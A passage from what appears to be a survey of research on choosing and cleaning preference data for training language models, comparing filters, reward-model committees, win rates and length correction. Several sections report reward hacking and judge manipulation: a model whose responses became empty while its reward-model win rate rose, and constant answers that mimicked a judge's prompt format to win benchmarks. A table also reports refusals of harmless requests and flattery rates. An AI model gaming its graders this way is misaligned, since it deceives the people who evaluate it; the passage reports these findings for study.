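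A developer can use this dependence by building a small validation set that represents a particular goal. Min and colleagues found that 50 examples were enough to detect the biases they had planted. But the examples have to resemble the training data. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when the validation set came from HelpSteer2 instead of HH-RLHF.

### Scores that change during training

Song describes alignment data as dynamic and dependent on the policy, and pair scores can change quickly even within one training run. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored 4,134 reasoning pairs by how useful their gradients were after 50, 150 and 250 steps. The rank correlation between early and late scores was below 0.5. Pairs that were informative at the start may become much less so as training continues, and pairs that were too hard may become useful. The paper's selection method, SAGE, therefore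 rescores the pairs at intervals, which requires extra computation.

Scores that depend on the model being trained are difficult to publish with a dataset. A publisher can report how often annotators agreed, but an influence score is meaningful only for a particular model, validation set and stage of training. A difficulty ranking averaged over several models would carry over better to other models. Developers could then test a few cutoffs on their own model, since larger models can use more of the hard pairs.

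## Comparisons of whole datasets and of cleaning methods

Developers can choose among public datasets, or check whether cleaning one helps, by training the same model on each version of the data with the same settings and comparing the results.

### Five datasets under the same settings

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models with DPO on five datasets, keeping each model's training settings fixed across datasets. The datasets were the Tülu 3 preference mix, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the ORPO mix (a collection of high-scoring pairs from other public datasets) and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected response is a program with deliberately inserted bugs. The table shows average scores over 14 benchmarks for two of the models.

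| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | none | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 preference mix | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | about 44,000 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,000 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

Both models had first been fine-tuned on Tülu 3's own instruction-following data, which may have favored the Tülu 3 preference mix. But that mix also did best for the other six models, which their own developers had fine-tuned. The order of the ORPO mix and UltraFeedback is less certain, because the paper's summary table and detailed tables swap the two datasets' scores for those six models.

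The datasets differ in size as well as quality. Llama and Qwen went through each dataset once, in batches of 128 pairs, so they received about 2,100 updates from the Tülu 3 mix and about 80 from HelpSteer2. The comparison can help a developer choose a dataset, but it doesn't show which dataset has better individual pairs. Larger datasets don't always give better results, since a much smaller set of pairs won one of the comparisons by Shen and colleagues.

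An average over benchmarks can also hide large changes. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 57.9 to 70.7, the best result of the five, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Two of the 14 benchmarks test programming. If those two had counted for half of the average, this dataset would have ranked second for Llama instead of last.

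### Dropping pairs that a reward model disputes

Djuhera and colleagues then scored every response with FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets. The check is not fully independent, because FsfairX was trained on several public datasets, including UltraFeedback.

Agreement between the labels and the reward model was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because bugs are easier to recognize than small differences in helpfulness. Yet training on this dataset gave Llama the lowest average of the five. Agreement with a reward model is therefore a poor guide for choosing between datasets that differ in size and subject.

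The same signal was useful within a single dataset. Djuhera and colleagues dropped the pairs in which the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one and retrained on the rest. The average rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for all five datasets and both models. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because each filtered dataset comes from the same source as its unfiltered version, and its smaller size should, if anything, have been a disadvantage.

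Selecting for a large reward margin worked less well than checking the order. On HelpSteer3, the successor of HelpSteer2, keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest margins lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose responses were in the right order raised it by 0.7 and 0.4. The margin filter probably kept fewer pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

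### The UltraMix recipe

Djuhera and colleagues combined the order check with other filters to build UltraMix, a dataset drawn from all five sources. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled each prompt with its type of task, its difficulty and its quality. They then selected pairs in five steps:

1. Keep a pair if its prompt is good or excellent and not very easy, and if FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
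2. In each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses have the lowest rewards. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't take up too much of the mix.
3. If a prompt occurs more than once, keep the pair whose chosen response has the highest reward. About 170,000 pairs remain.
4. Add 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code, that also pass the order check.
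5. Add 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning with high rewards, even if the prompt is only of average quality.

The table compares these stages with the Tülu 3 mix and with simpler filters. IFEval is the benchmark of precise instructions.

| Training data | Llama, average | Llama, IFEval | Llama, HumanEval | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mix | 53.96 | 80.35 | 67.24 | 59.56 |
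| Tülu 3 mix, order check only | 54.94 | 80.74 | 68.76 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 3 | 54.16 | 79.38 | 65.61 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix after step 4 | 55.36 | 80.19 | 68.06 | 61.62 |
| UltraMix after step 5 | 56.04 | 81.13 | 69.05 | 62.05 |
| UltraMix sources, order check only | 51.74 | 77.61 | 59.05 | 57.77 |
| UltraMix sources, prompt quality only | 53.29 | 79.74 | 64.07 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without the order check | 52.86 | 79.93 | 60.98 | 58.79 |

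After step 3, both models scored slightly higher on average than with the Tülu 3 mix but worse on instruction following and code. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of prompts that ask for information or reasoning, which they think help with many other tasks. In their breakdown, the share of information-seeking prompts fell from 38.3% in the Tülu 3 mix to 31.4%, and the share of reasoning prompts fell from 9.1% to 5.6%. The number of coding pairs did not fall, so a shortage of code examples can't explain the lower HumanEval scores.

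The cutoff in step 2 may have contributed. It compares Bradley-Terry rewards across different prompts, which can be misleading. If the rewards tend to be low for some type of task, the cutoff removes many pairs of that type even when their responses are good. Applying the cutoff separately to each type of task would reduce this problem.

The 3,000 pairs from step 5 make up less than 2% of the final dataset, yet adding them improved 13 of the 14 benchmark scores for both models. Some of the improvement could be chance, because the tables give only one score per benchmark and no measure of variation between training runs.

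UltraMix takes 81% of its pairs from the Tülu 3 mix and is 30% smaller, yet all eight models did better with it. Much simpler cleaning would have achieved part of this improvement. For Llama, applying only the order check to the Tülu 3 mix gave a higher average than the first three steps of the recipe. For Qwen, the two averages were equal.

### Thirteen cleaning methods

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods fall into three families:

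- **Judge model.** GPT-4o scores both responses and disputes the label if the rejected one scores higher. Developers then remove the pair or flip its label, which makes two methods.
- **Reward models.** One approach trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and disputes the labels with the smallest average reward margins. Another has six public reward models vote, and disputes a label if all of them, or more than half, oppose it. With removal and flipping, this makes six methods.
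- **Heuristics.** Two methods tag each prompt by its content and keep about 6,000 prompts that are complex or varied. Three others use the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) described below.

IFD compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{ppl}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{ppl}(y)}$$

Perplexity (ppl) is high when a text is hard for a language model to predict. An IFD above 1 means that the prompt made the response harder to predict, so the response may not match the prompt. One of the three methods removes pairs according to the IFD of the chosen response. The other two use the difference between the two responses' IFDs to either remove pairs or flip labels.

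Yeh and Li applied every method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They measured the average reward that a separate reward model gave to the trained model's responses. They also had GPT-4o compare 200 responses with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. The win-tie rate is the share of these comparisons that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. Each cell in the table shows the win-tie rate, then the average reward.

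| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 49.0%, 6.113 | 67.5%, 4.189 | 73.0%, 6.928 | 47.0%, 5.657 |
| Smallest margins, remove | 68.0%, 6.333 | 68.0%, 3.889 | 66.5%, 6.482 | 63.5%, 6.534 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 61.5%, 6.278 | 63.0%, 4.050 | 52.5%, 3.273 | 52.0%, 5.211 |
| Majority vote, remove | 70.5%, 7.287 | 65.0%, 4.253 | 77.0%, 8.478 | 75.0%, 6.834 |
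| Majority vote, flip | 69.5%, 7.010 | 63.5%, 4.028 | 55.0%, 3.179 | 49.5%, 5.458 |
| Complex prompts, keep | 76.0%, 6.720 | 63.5%, 4.001 | 78.0%, 7.034 | 55.0%, 6.518 |

Removing pairs with doubtful labels usually worked better than flipping the labels. Each of five methods for finding doubtful labels was tested with both removal and flipping on the four datasets, and removal led to the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. This fits the audit of HH-RLHF by Yeh and colleagues, which found that many doubtful pairs had two bad responses or no clear winner.

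Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs whose labels conflicted with the majority vote and 50 whose labels did not. Many of the conflicting pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products, so flipping their labels would not fix them.

### A committee against a single judge

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, well ahead of removal by GPT-4o on three of them. Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one. They explain that when both responses are harmful, a single judge must pick one and so agrees with the label about half the time, whereas a committee tends to split, which makes the pair more likely to be removed.

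The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. If six models each voted at random, at least four would oppose the label in 22 of 64 cases, or 34%. A single judge voting at random would oppose it in 50%. The committee should therefore remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge would. Its models may be better at judging responses, since all six are specialized reward models with high scores on RewardBench. The benchmark did not test any of them alone, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of the number of judges from the effect of their skill.

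The committee's advantage carried over to other training methods. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and seven alternatives on the four datasets, and removal by majority vote raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. One alternative was rDPO, the loss designed for flipped labels, so cleaning was still useful with a robust loss.

Results for other base models depended on the dataset. Across five models trained with DPO, the same cleaning raised the average reward for all five on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. Cleaning may have helped less on HelpSteer2 because NVIDIA had already discarded many doubtful annotations from it.

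### Why win-tie rates and rewards disagree

On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest margins gave a win-tie rate of 68.0%, one of the best results, but the average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889. All 13 methods had win-tie rates above 50% on this dataset, but only three raised the average reward. In 24 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset across all four datasets, the win-tie rate was above 50% while the average reward fell.

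Two equally good models can both have a win-tie rate above 50%, because ties count for both. If 30% of comparisons are ties and each model wins 35%, both have a win-tie rate of 65%. A rate of 68.0% could therefore mean almost no improvement. With 200 comparisons, it also has a standard error of about three points. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately would remove the ambiguity caused by ties.

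The average rewards also have problems. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs in which all six reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one lowered the average from 6.318 to 3.273, but removing the pairs in which most of them did so raised it to 8.478. The second filter removes all the pairs that the first does and more, so it is hard to see why the first would lower the average so much. Training runs on this dataset may vary a great deal, for example in how often the resulting model refuses.

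### How much data to remove

Filters based on margin size need a cutoff. The table shows the average reward after removing different shares of each dataset, starting with the smallest margins.

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
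| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data, but the rewards only weakly support this. On UltraFeedback, every removal lowered the reward, and larger removals lowered it more. On HelpSteer2, removing 10% lowered the reward by 0.85, but removing 20% left it about the same as with the full dataset. The main comparison also uses the best of the four shares for each dataset, which makes the methods that need a cutoff look better than they should.

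The method that keeps complex prompts uses neither the responses nor the labels, and it keeps only about 4% of HH-RLHF. It still had the highest win-tie rate on that dataset and a better average reward than the uncleaned data. Perhaps complex prompts are unusually valuable, but Llama 3 8B may also have done better because it trained for far fewer steps. The comparison lacks a random subset of the same size, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

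### Agreement among several evaluators

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) did include a random subset. They had Mistral 7B write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Three copies of the language model Qwen3 8B then graded every response from 1 to 10, one copy for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 points from each grade.

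A response counted as desirable if all three grades were at least 7, and as undesirable if all were at most 4. The variance of the grades also had to be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) met these criteria. Yao and colleagues trained Mistral on them with KTO, which learns from single responses labeled as good or bad instead of from preference pairs.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval |
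|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Random responses | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Highest helpfulness grades | 1,871 | 7.18 | 53.2% |
| All three evaluators agree | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

On MT-Bench, the agreement filter beat the random subset by 0.40 points, several times the variation between runs. Most of that gap came from random data making the model worse. The filtered data raised the score only 0.09 points above that of the model before training. With the filter, however, Mistral's score on MT-Bench's mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the grade for conciseness counted against long derivations. Llama 3.1 8B's overall score also fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

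It is also unclear which part of the filter matters. The flaw finder makes a correction of at most 0.15 points, and removing it added only 172 examples to the selection. The effect was still large, with an MT-Bench score of 7.24, below the untrained model's.

The variance rule is also puzzling. Three grades between 7 and 10 have a variance of at most 2, or 3 by the sample formula, so a limit of 2.5 should exclude almost nothing. Yet Yao and colleagues report that the selection grew to 4,297 examples when they removed the rule, so the rule they ran probably differed from the one they describe.

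The exact choice of examples seems to matter less. When Yao and colleagues changed the grading instructions or used a different evaluator model, the new selections shared 71% to 85% of their examples with the original selection, but the MT-Bench scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48.

### Random selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and a judge labels pairs of them. Since labels cost money, a developer might try to pick the most informative pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compares this active selection with picking pairs at random.

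Their active method selects the prompts with the highest estimated entropy, which is the average negative log-probability of the sampled responses. From the responses to these prompts, it then selects the pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward. Both methods had the same number of labels. The table shows win rates against the model before DPO on harmlessness prompts from HH-RLHF, averaged over three runs.

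| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random pairs did better in five of the six cases, and by 18.7 points in one of them. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active method and 9 seconds with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suspect that a capable policy's own responses are informative enough that almost any sample of them will do.

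Active selection had some advantages. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, all three models kept slightly higher accuracy on general benchmarks. When a weaker reward model supplied the labels, active selection also prevented some large drops in accuracy. With the safety reward model Beaver, Gemma's benchmark accuracy barely changed under active selection but fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs. The standard deviation of that drop was 15.9, so probably one of the three runs collapsed.

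The experiment tested only one selection rule, and another might have done better. Longer responses are usually less probable, so prompts that call for long answers get a high entropy even if the model is fairly sure what to write. The tested rule also selects for large implicit margins, whereas alignment potential is higher for small ones.

Random data did badly in Yao and colleagues' experiment and well here, perhaps because the labels differ. Labeling a random response good or bad teaches the model little, because the response is often mediocre. Two random responses to the same prompt can still differ in a useful way, and an online judge gives each pair a new label. Cleaning an old dataset is a different task, because many of its labels may be wrong.

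### When the filter and the grader are alike

Suppose a reward model slightly favors responses with headings. A developer who uses it to clean a dataset will keep more pairs in which the chosen response has headings, and a policy trained on those pairs will learn to write more headings. If a similar reward model then grades the policy, the policy's score will rise even if its answers haven't improved.

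In one run by Oh and colleagues, Beaver both labeled the pairs used to train Gemma 2B and computed Gemma's win rate. Gemma's responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Its win rate had still risen from 50% to more than 70%.

Yao and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They computed a win rate from labels by Qwen3, which had also selected the training data, and they warn that this win rate is not an independent measure. The model trained on random responses had a win rate of 78.3% over the original Mistral, although it scored lower on MT-Bench. The model trained on the agreed examples had a win rate of 90.7%.

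They therefore also used outside judges. On 129 new prompts, GPT-4o preferred the model trained on agreed examples in 50.4% of cases and a model trained with SimPO in 27.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave nearly the same result. These results support the claim that the filter helped, but the judges did not compare the filtered model with one trained on the random subset.

PrefCleanBench uses GPT-4o both to clean data and to judge the trained models. This did not give the GPT-4o filter an obvious advantage, since its win-tie rates after removal were below 50% on two of the four datasets. The link between the committee and the reward-model graders is harder to assess. The main grader is not on the committee, but one of the two backup graders belongs to the same QRM family as a committee member.

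The QRM grader still scored removal by majority vote higher than no cleaning on three datasets. On UltraFeedback, however, it scored the uncleaned data higher than all 13 cleaned versions, so the small gain there under the main grader depends on the choice of grader.

Djuhera and colleagues largely avoided the problem by testing their models on benchmarks with known answers or automatic checks. FsfairX can't raise a score on a mathematics test just by favoring a style. But such benchmarks leave out most of what people want from a chat model, such as tone or good advice.

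### How much evidence each score has

The table lists the main scores and filters that researchers have tested by training models on the selected data. The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

| Score or filter | Data | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two responses (Shen and colleagues) | four datasets | four | helped mainly the smallest reward model |
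| DCRM | UltraFeedback prompts, 13 ways of making pairs | three | correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate |
| Preference difference (Lin and colleagues) | HH-RLHF | three | win rate 5 to 11 points higher than with all pairs |
| Alignment potential | two datasets | two | length-controlled win rate 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with random pairs |
| Selective DPO | a version of UltraFeedback | two | length-controlled win rate 12.0 and 6.7 points higher than with all pairs |
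| LossDiff-IRM | mainly UltraFeedback | five | win rate about 8.9 points higher than with all pairs |
| Order of the rewards (Djuhera and colleagues) | five datasets | two | benchmark average 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than with all pairs |
| Majority of six reward models (Yeh and Li) | four datasets | five | higher average reward than with all pairs in 15 of 20 cases |
| Agreement of three evaluators (Yao and colleagues) | prompts from two datasets | two | 0.40 points above random data on MT-Bench with Mistral |
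| Entropy and implicit margin (Oh and colleagues) | two datasets | four | no consistent gain over random pairs |

Most of these tests measure whether a score can pick good pairs within one dataset, and few measure whether it can predict which of several datasets will produce the best model. DCRM is the only score in the table with a reported correlation across datasets (0.59), and all 13 of its datasets share the same prompts. Even if the datasets were independent observations, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.06 to 0.86.

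UltraFeedback or its prompts appear in most of the rows, so a score that works there may mainly detect faults particular to that dataset. This is a concern because the same filters had quite different effects on the four datasets in PrefCleanBench.

Testing a score across datasets requires many datasets, because each adds only one observation, however many pairs it holds. With five datasets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A study as large as that of Djuhera and colleagues could therefore confirm a score only if the score correlated very strongly with the results.

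## Win rates and other measures of the trained model

Researchers check most data scores against a win rate, so the scores can only be as good as the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the strongest case for this measure in *Preference learning made easy*, where they prove that a form of win rate is the only measure of a policy that respects both people's preferences and how often the policy gives each response.

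### The win-rate theorem

The theorem concerns measures that depend on a policy, a set of prompts, an opponent, and the probability that people prefer one response to another. Zhang and Ranganath require such a measure to meet two conditions.

The first is preference-consistency. Suppose there is only one prompt, and the policy and the opponent each have one fixed response to it. The score must then equal $h(P)$, where $P$ is the probability that people prefer the policy's response and $h$ is a strictly increasing function.

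The second is prevalence-consistency. If a policy acts like policy 1 in 70% of cases and like policy 2 in the other 30%, its score must be 70% of policy 1's score plus 30% of policy 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

A measure meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

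where $\pi_0$ is the opponent. With $h(P)=P$, this is the ordinary win rate. The result is easy to see when the number of possible responses is finite. Any policy is then a mixture of policies that always give the same response, so the second condition reduces the score to an average over single comparisons, and the first condition gives the value of each comparison.

The second condition is open to dispute because it excludes measures of the worst case, such as the quality of a policy's worst 1% of responses, and measures of variety. Under this condition, a policy that alternates between two equally good poems must score the same as one that always writes the first.

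The choice of $h$ can also change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, and another has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 15% chance on the rest. The first has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57%. If $h$ is the log-odds, the second scores higher, 1.43 against 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this log-odds version equals the policy's average reward minus the opponent's (prompt-dependent constants cancel). Win rates and average rewards can therefore disagree, as they often did in PrefCleanBench, even when the same judge supplies both. Zhang and Ranganath show that every choice of $h$ gives the same best policy if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but different choices can rank other policies differently.

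The theorem takes the preferences as given. If annotators reward confident mistakes, a policy that makes them will have a high win rate, and the theorem does not rule this out. It also covers only what follows from preferences alone. The proof does not make other information, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, any less useful.

### Loss, ranking accuracy and failed training runs

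The theorem is a good argument against judging a policy by its DPO loss or by how well it ranks held-out pairs. Neither measure accounts for how often the policy would write the responses in those pairs.

Suppose a model answers the egg question correctly 40% of the time, says "four minutes" 40% of the time and writes nonsense otherwise. The dataset compares only the first two answers. After training, the probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%. The probability of the correct answer has fallen by a quarter and that of "four minutes" by three quarters, so with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64. But the new model's win rate against the old one is only 34% if the correct answer always beats "four minutes", both beat nonsense, and ties count as half a win.

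For supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, Zhang and Ranganath derive the ideal win rate from a property of the data. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, the trained model's win rate over that model should be

$$0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_y\big[\bar P(x,y)\big]$$

where $\bar P(x,y)$ is the average probability that response $y$ beats another response from the same model. If all responses are equally good, the variance is zero and training gains nothing. If the better response always wins and the model almost never repeats itself, the variance is 1/12 and the win rate is 67%. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning came close to the predicted win rates.

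Reinforcement learning performed much worse than predicted. On HH-RLHF, policies trained with a learned reward model had win rates of 55% to 70%, depending on $\beta$. When the researchers replaced the reward model with the judge that defined the correct preferences, the win rates were only 42% to 55%. Across all their settings, the training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. A low win rate can therefore result from a poor training run, and a researcher who trains only once on each dataset may wrongly blame the data.

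### Length and its correction

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, so a policy can raise its win rate by padding its answers. "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" reports that one GPT-4 model's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be brief to 64.3% when it was told to be wordy.

Their correction, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes, fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

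$$P(\text{policy wins on }x)=\sigma\Big(a+b\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta\ell_x/s\big)+c\,d_x\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the general difference between the policy and its opponent, $\Delta\ell_x$ is the difference in length between their responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. Because $\tanh$ levels off, extremely long responses have a limited effect. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over the prompts with the length term removed. If a policy wins 60% of the time on every prompt and length contributes 0.3 to its log-odds of 0.41, the corrected win rate is 53%.

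The correction narrowed the range of win rates for the brief and wordy versions of GPT-4 to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But the regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, because it uses only the number of characters or words.

People's judgments raise the same problem. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained an Arabic-English model with 4 billion parameters to follow norms from Islamic ethical and legal traditions. One version used their 2,800 expert-checked example answers, a second used these and 5,400 preference pairs, and a baseline used neither. The baseline's answers averaged 152 words, compared with 340 for the first version and 335 for the second.

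Three experts compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The longer an answer was relative to the baseline's, the more likely it was to win, with correlations of 0.36 for the first version and 0.25 for the second. The experts wanted answers to give context and report scholarly disagreement, which takes more words. Correcting for length might therefore remove some of the improvement the researchers wanted, but the uncorrected win rate could partly reflect wordiness.

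### Constant answers

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a model that gave the same answer to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and scored 83.0 on ArenaHard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The answer was unrelated to the prompts, but it imitated the format of the instructions to the judge model, so the judge misread where the responses began and ended and picked that answer.

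The judge in that attack was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and judge models have improved greatly since. Researchers have also trained judges to resist such tricks. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that models checking answers against a known solution often accepted a lone colon or an empty opening such as "Thought process:" as correct. Adding such openings, labeled as wrong, to a judge's training data nearly eliminated the problem.

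Constant answers can also appear without an attacker. In one run by Oh and colleagues, all of Gemma's sampled responses became empty, but its win rate according to the reward model rose above 70%. Reading a few responses, or counting how often a model gives the same response to different prompts, would expose both cases.

### When both responses fail

A policy can also win by giving the less bad of two useless answers. Sencar and colleagues let their experts mark a comparison as "Both Fail" when neither answer was adequate, separately from a tie between good answers. The table shows the results for 150 prompts, nearly all with three judgments.

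| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Tie | Both fail | Second model's win rate without ties and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and examples only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 78% |
| Baseline and examples plus pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 78% |
| Examples only and examples plus pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 57% |

The two trained versions had the same win rate against the baseline (last column), but both models failed more often in the second comparison. The researchers suspect that training on the preference pairs caused some of these failures. For two of the three experts, only 5% and 12.5% of the prompts on which both answers failed in the second comparison had also failed in the first.

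The evidence for this is weak, though. In the direct comparison, the version trained on the pairs won slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experts also had very different standards. In the first comparison, one marked both answers as failures 32% of the time, while the other two did so 6% and 5% of the time. Their overall agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.14. Letting assessors fail both answers gives information about absolute quality, but the failure rates are hard to compare across studies unless the assessors share a threshold for failure.

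The both-fail rate also depends on the opponent. If the opponent gives an adequate answer, the policy's failure counts as an ordinary loss, so the rate is only a lower bound on how often the policy fails.

### Capabilities lost in preference training

A win rate on chat prompts may not show that a model has become worse at mathematics or programming. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures such losses after DPO on HH-RLHF and proposes BALIGN, a method for selecting preference pairs that cause less damage.

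The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on the helpfulness part. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

| Measure | Before DPO | All pairs | Random 5% | Selective DPO, 5% | BALIGN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
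| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Ranking accuracy | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 |

Training on all pairs lowered the average by 5.4 points, with the largest losses in following precise instructions and in mathematics. Selective DPO had raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in its developers' experiments. In this experiment, the model trained with it had the best ranking accuracy but lost almost as much capability as the model trained on all pairs. This experiment did not test the developers' exact method, because it kept 5% of the pairs and they had kept half.

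BALIGN gives each pair a risk score with three parts. The first is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model. The second is their difference in length, and the third is the overlap between the pair's vocabulary and that of general tasks such as mathematics. The method scales each part to between 0 and 1, adds them after applying a weight to the third, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals.

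Kim and colleagues argue that a large difference in log-probability is risky in either direction. If the model already gives the chosen response a much higher probability, training exaggerates that preference, and if it gives the rejected one a much higher probability, training has to change the model a great deal. They tested log-probability difference, length difference and vocabulary overlap separately, sorting the pairs into fifths by each. Training on the lowest fifth by log-probability difference lowered the model's general capability by 0.08 points, and training on the highest fifth lowered it by 3.48. For length difference, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19. Vocabulary overlap did not predict lost capability, but pairs with more overlap improved ranking accuracy less.

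Much of BALIGN's advantage over the full dataset comes from training on fewer pairs, since training on a random 5% also avoided most of the loss in capability. BALIGN preserved 0.2 to 1.2 more points of capability than random selection across two models and both parts of HH-RLHF. The largest gain, shown in the table, comes mostly from HumanEval, where the difference is nine of 164 problems. Ranking accuracy was also 1.5 to 4.9 points higher with BALIGN than with random pairs. The researchers did not measure win rates, so it is unclear whether people would prefer the resulting model's answers.

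### Changes in refusals, length and flattery

Benchmarks of ability can also miss changes in how a model treats its users. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers rather than preference pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on subsets of about 300,000 examples, chosen by different rules but with the same number of tokens in each subset.

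The table shows results when each rule kept 10% of the data. Win rates compare each model with the one trained on random examples. Flattery errors are cases where the model agreed with a user's false claim or leading opinion.

| Measure | Random | Highest loss | Highest quality score | Balanced traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 67.9 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 71.4 |
| Win rate | 50.0% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
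| Refusal of harmful requests | 81.2% | 76.9% | 85.1% | 81.9% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 9.6% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Average length in tokens | 184 | 202 | 207 | 190 |
| Flattery errors | 24.7% | 28.5% | 26.8% | 25.2% |

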